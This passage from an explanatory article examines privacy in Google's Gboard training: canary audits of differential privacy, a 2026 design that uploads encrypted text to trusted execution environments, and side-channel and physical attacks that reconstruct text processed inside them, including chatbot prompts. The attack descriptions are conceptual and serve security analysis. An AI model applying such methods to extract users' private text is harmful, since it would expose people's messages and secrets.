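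The gap arises partly because the proof covers a much better-informed attacker, who may also choose the most revealing text possible. The canary test used random phrases and measured only the finished model's probabilities. *CANIFE*, a method for measuring privacy in federated learning, uses specially designed canaries to better estimate what a realistic attacker could learn, because formal guarantees may overstate leakage in practice. The noise is still needed, because audits that simulate the better-informed attacker measure much more leakage.

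Sometimes the measured leakage is larger than the stated ε seems to allow. Rashid and colleagues recovered 29 of 125 secrets at an ε of 2. If that guarantee had covered each secret as a whole, three guesses at a random phone number would almost never succeed. But their participants applied it to single training examples, and more than half the secrets occurred more than once. Some secrets may also have been easy to guess, or the model may have already memorised them, since the Enron emails are public. Repeated text also weakened the protection in the Stack Overflow simulation. With the same ε of 18.8 per user, the model memorised 12 canaries when users held their own posts and 48 when the posts were shuffled, because shuffling spread the copies over many more users.

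An audit cannot certify that a model is safe, because a stronger attack may find leaks that a weaker one missed. Rashid and colleagues attacked a BERT model in two ways, with the server's help. When they tried to tell planted secrets from similar invented ones, they correctly picked 122 of the 200 planted secrets but wrongly picked 87 of the 200 invented ones. By the calculation above, this shows only that ε is at least 0.34, which would mean excellent privacy if it were the true value. When they prompted the model instead, it reproduced 110 of the 200 planted secrets.

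## Uploading encrypted text to protected server hardware

An audit of a finished model can expose a false privacy claim, but it cannot confirm that the server added the required noise. Google's newest training system, which Daly and colleagues announced on 2 October 2026, lets outsiders check this. In exchange, phones now upload the encrypted text itself instead of updates.

### How the hardware protects text

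Whoever administers an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a server that the processor isolates from the rest. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, so the administrator sees only scrambled data. Google uses two commercial versions, AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Each protects a whole virtual machine, a software-simulated computer that shares a physical server with others.

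A phone also needs to check which program will read its text. The processor therefore produces an attestation, a signed statement of the exact firmware, operating system and program running in the TEE. According to Google Research, the signature relies on a cryptographic identity unique to each chip. The statement contains hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one character of the software changes, so anyone can compare them with the fingerprints of the published program. Trusting the signature requires trusting the company that made the chip. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the chip maker is independent of the company running the server and does not collude with it.

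According to *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which describes the system's design, secure aggregation is hard to scale, is vulnerable to fake phones, and gives a worse trade-off between privacy and accuracy than a trusted server would.

### From typed text to a noised model

Daly and colleagues describe the following steps:

1. The phone prepares its text and downloads a public encryption key from the key service, a program that runs in TEEs of its own.
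2. The phone checks that a public log contains both the key service's software and an access policy, which lists the programs that may read the text.
3. The phone encrypts the text, ties it to the policy and uploads it to ordinary storage.
4. When training starts, the key service checks the attestation of the TEE that asks for the text. It hands over the decryption key only if the software matches the policy.
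5. The program trains the model with a cap and noise, and releases only noised models to Google's engineers.
6. The key service erases the keys after a set time.

The access policy contains the entire Python training program and the fingerprints of the software that runs it, so publishing the policy also publishes the program. Nobody can change or delete entries in the log, and a phone uploads only if it receives proof that its policy is in the log. Google therefore cannot quietly give one phone a different policy from everybody else's.

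The phone checks only the key service, which then checks the training machines, so training can begin days after the phone has disconnected. For large jobs, one TEE runs the program and assigns parts of the work to other TEEs after checking their attestations.

The key service also prevents Google from repeating training with fresh noise, which would let somebody average the results and cancel part of the noise. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program releases a model every 10 rounds and saves its progress after each round. If the machine fails during round 206, a replacement may resume from the progress saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because that would release the round 200 model a second time.

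Once the keys expire, nobody can decrypt the text, not even the approved program. If keys last 30 days and collection takes six, training has to finish within the remaining 24. Cheu and colleagues describe key expiry as a best effort that outsiders cannot verify, because the key service has to rely on the operator's clock. If the operator sets the clock far wrong, new keys look expired or not yet valid and phones stop uploading, which deters an operator who still wants uploads. An operator who already had enough uploads could perhaps stop the clock to keep the old keys valid, though the key service would still give them only to approved programs.

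### What changed in training

The table compares the older system, in which phones computed updates, with the new one. All rounds combined text or updates from 6,500 phones.

| Measurement | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: contributions used | 8.5 million phones over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads, collected in about six days |
| English model: most turns per phone in 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
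| English model: fewest rounds between turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier needed for a ρ of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English model in live use: ρ | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live use: training time | Two months | Three weeks |

Training the Japanese model for 3,000 rounds took 19.5 million turns. In the older system, 8.5 million phones took those turns, an average of more than two each. The new program had 17.8 million uploads, so it needed to use most of them only once. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable text. Interruptions stopped few phones from uploading, since preparing an upload is much less work than training a model.

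Because all the uploads arrive before training starts, the program can also plan which phones take part and when. The English model had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds before any phone needed a second turn. In the older system, a phone could return after six days even if the server had not yet reached many others. When phones take fewer turns, spaced further apart, the same privacy guarantee requires less noise.

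In the live test, each group consisted of 3.5 million phones. The best of the new models made no difference to people's typing speed or to how often they changed Gboard's suggestions. At a δ of 10⁻¹⁰, the lower ρ cuts ε from about 8.3 to 4.7. If the odds that a phone took part are even, it also cuts the best possible success rate of guessing whether the phone did from 71% to 63%. The live test shows equal quality with stronger privacy, although Daly and colleagues claim better accuracy in their summary. They tried only one configuration per model, so better results may be possible.

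The new figure matters more because it can be checked than because of its size. The older system had reached a far lower ρ in Brazil, where Google could use more phones.

The new system has also not yet trained a model too large for phones. Its largest so far has 10 million weights, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million. Servers should eventually train much larger models, but Google first has to bring graphics processors into the protected environment and speed up communication between the machines.

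### What outsiders can now check

The published program now includes the step that adds the noise. An auditor can read the program to see whether it caps each phone's contribution and adds enough noise, then rebuild the software from its source code and compare the fingerprints. In Daly and colleagues' sample policy, the program stops if ρ would exceed 0.58.

The design also blocks some attacks on secure aggregation. Phones no longer receive a model, so a malicious server cannot send Ana a different model from everyone else's. Fake phones also help an attacker much less, because the program adds all the noise itself instead of relying on each phone to add a share.

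*DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding up updates inside a TEE is not enough to protect them from the operator. The operator controls what enters the TEE and may let in only one phone's update, so that the total is that update. It can also return the TEE to an earlier state, repeat a round without one phone, and subtract the totals to find that phone's update. In Google's design, the noise hides the single update in the first case, and the key service's records should prevent the second.

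These protections depend on someone inspecting the system. Daly and colleagues mention no outside audit of the training system, but the security firm Trail of Bits audited a similar one, the TEEs in which Meta runs AI features on WhatsApp messages. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an attacker who broke into a TEE once could reuse its attestation indefinitely. The attacker could then set up a fake server anywhere, and WhatsApp users' phones would send it their messages. Meta has since fixed the flaw.

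### What the operator can load privately

The operator can load settings and other data while the published program is running, and these do not appear in the log. They can include a secret procedure that processes each person's text separately before training. Daly and colleagues argue that the privacy guarantee still holds, because the program applies the cap and the noise afterwards, whatever the procedure produces.

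Google had already relied on this argument in 2025 for its Recorder app, where a language model in a TEE sorts transcripts into topics and only noised counts leave the TEE. The model, a 4-billion-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, reads one transcript at a time, and the software clears the model's working memory after each one so that one person's words cannot affect the answer about another's. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of a voice note containing a client's name, insurance policy number, email address and home address, which the model reduces to a label such as "reminder".

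The analyst can change the question the model answers about each transcript at any time, without a new policy. Even if the question were whether a transcript mentions a particular client, any single upload would barely affect the noised count.

The guarantee for Recorder is an ε of 1. Lagzdin and Ramage say it covers a user, while Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload separately. Both descriptions can be true only if each phone uploads once in the period covered. A phone that uploaded every day for a week could have a total ε of 7.

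Cheu and colleagues also show that a setting can leak information even when the program chooses it automatically. The program limits how many topics one upload may count towards, and sets that limit to the 83rd percentile of the number of topics per upload. Suppose an attacker surrounds Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, 82 with one topic and 17 with two, the second being embarrassing. When the 100 counts are sorted from lowest to highest, the 83rd is 1 if Alice's upload has one topic and 2 if it has both. The limit would therefore reveal her secret, so the program also adds noise when it calculates the percentile.

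Secret procedures are a bigger concern if the hardware leaks. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) tested software that lets outsiders run their own code on protected data, as Google planned to allow for advertising. The code could not send the data out openly, but it could signal it to the server's operator through traces that its activity left on the shared hardware. The code sent at least 497 kilobits per second this way. At that rate, sending the roughly 1,600 words that an average Gboard phone trained on in 2018 would take less than a fifth of a second.

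Zhang, Cheu and colleagues did not test Google's training system, but a secret procedure there could in principle leak information in the same way. An auditor can tell from the published program whether it accepts secret procedures, but not what those procedures do. Daly and colleagues concede that their argument about secret procedures does not cover this kind of leak.

### Attacks on the hardware

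A TEE hides the contents of memory, but not everything about how a program uses it. The program shares the cache and other parts of the processor with software that the operator controls, and that software can detect which memory locations the program accesses. Indirect leaks like this are called side channels. If a program keeps its count for "biopsy" in one location and its count for "dinner" in another, someone who can see which location it accesses can tell which word it has just read.

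A program that leaks data can still pass attestation, because attestation shows only which program is running, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out.

Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for such leaks in the code Google had deployed to find frequent items in data from many phones. They could attack users' privacy on AMD's hardware by watching how the code's behaviour changed with the data. The code's programmers acknowledged the problem and said they were working on stronger protection.

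In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) rebuilt whole messages that a user had sent to a chatbot running on Intel's hardware. Before a language model can process text, a program looks up the number for each word or word piece in a table. The researchers recorded which parts of the table the program touched and worked backwards to the text. *OTRO* (2026) reports over 90% similarity between the rebuilt and original text across several model families. The attack runs entirely in software on the host machine and worked on all three generations of Intel server processors tested.

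A training program would probably leak in a similar way, even if phones had already converted their words to numbers. In Gboard's 2018 model, each word had an input row of 96 numbers. At four bytes per number, a row fills six of the 64-byte blocks that the attack can tell apart, so looking up "biopsy" would touch blocks that no other word's row uses. But Hornetz and colleagues attacked chatbots, not a training run, and a program that processes many phones' text at once on several machines may be harder to track.

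Both chip makers exclude these side channels from their hardware's security guarantees, so software developers have to deal with them. In its security notice on *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that programmers can prevent the attack by following its guidelines. Hornetz and colleagues built a version of the table lookup that accesses memory in the same way for every word, and found the slowdown acceptable in tests with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Because Google publishes its training program, auditors could check whether it includes such protections, although that is much harder than checking that it adds noise.

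Attackers have also found ways around some of the chip makers' fixes. Intel changed TDX to stop attackers from pausing a program after each instruction to observe it, but *TDXploit* shows that a flaw in the fix let attackers still pause programs this way with more than 99.99% accuracy. *CounterSEVeillance* (2025) describes an attack on fully patched AMD machines through performance counters, which record events inside the processor. The paper identifies 228 kinds of event that a malicious operator could read.

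Physical attacks are harder for software to prevent. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers attached a home-made probe to a server's memory slots and watched the traffic between memory and processor. According to CyberInsider, the attack affected recent Intel and AMD server processors, but it also required full control of the operating system. In Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), the founder of the security company runZero says that TEEs on servers do not withstand physical attacks, which Intel and AMD consider out of scope.

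That is awkward for a design meant to remove the need to trust the operator, because the operator usually has physical access. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article published by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, makes this argument about WhatsApp and names an insider at Meta as the biggest concern. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, are similarly doubtful about TEEs on servers and less worried about AI that runs entirely on the phone. A chatbot has to read one person's message to answer it, while training a keyboard model requires only patterns shared by many people, but in both cases the server decrypts individual text inside the TEE.

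How much a user gains or loses therefore depends on the attacker. An employee who browses stored uploads, or a hacker who copies them, cannot read them, whereas an unprotected update reveals most of the words it was computed from. An operator who controls the machines could mount the attacks above and, if the attacks succeeded, read the text directly instead of reconstructing it from a gradient. With secure aggregation, even an operator who broke into the server's memory would find only masked updates and their total.

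Zhang, Cheu and colleagues suggest having an independent company relay the uploads as a partial remedy, so that the operator cannot easily steer a chosen person's text to a machine it is watching. Daly and colleagues do not describe such a relay for Gboard.

### Adding cryptography inside the hardware

In May 2026 Gascón and Raykova acknowledged that researchers would keep finding new side channels, and argued that data should stay protected even when a TEE fails. Their solution for analytics runs Willow, the one-message form of secure aggregation, inside the TEE, so that an attacker who breaks into the hardware would find only encrypted contributions and a noised total. Google is using this first for SafetyCore, the service behind Android's on-device safety features.

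The method does not transfer directly to the new training system because Willow can only add numbers. Training requires computing a gradient from each person's words, and Google's program decrypts the words to do so. Phones could compute the updates themselves and send them through Willow, but that would bring back the work that the 2026 design took off them. Google therefore protects its keyboard users' text with one defence, rather than the two independent defences it uses for simple statistics. Gascón and Raykova say they want to extend the method to more kinds of computation.

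### Whether this is still federated learning

Google's 2017 announcement described federated learning as a way to train a shared model while keeping all the training data on the phone. In 2019, Google researchers and others agreed on a more explicit definition, in which each participant's raw data is "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred" and participants send only focused updates for immediate combination. McMahan and Thakurta still described the method this way in 2022. The 2026 system does not meet that definition, because phones transfer their raw data.

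Daly, Eichner and colleagues proposed a new definition of federated learning in 2024, two years before the system was announced. It keeps the idea of many participants training one model under a coordinator, but does not specify where the data must be. Under this definition, a complete system should let participants control their data, which programs may use it, and how well those programs anonymise the results. The researchers say they do not want to draw a hard line around the term, and that calling a system federated has never been enough to describe its privacy.

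The argument for the new definition is good. If the purpose of federated learning was always privacy, the location of the computation is a means to it. The old definition included systems that sent readable updates to a curious server, although the server could recover most of a user's words. A system that uploads encrypted text and releases only noised models may well reveal less.

The older definition, though, has the practical advantage that an expert with a phone can check whether text leaves the device, while the new promise also depends on server hardware with known flaws. Many people still understand the term in the old sense. Wu and colleagues, who study TEEs, wrote in 2026 that participants train a model without sharing their raw data. Google's own help page for Gboard still used the term that way in June 2026.

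Gboard also has not fully met the standard set by the new definition. Daly, Eichner and colleagues wanted people to be able to read a plain summary of each computation that used their data, and to choose between computations or let an organisation they trust choose for them. Gboard users can refuse to take part and can read the public access policy, but Google writes that policy, and users would need to read Python to understand what it allows.
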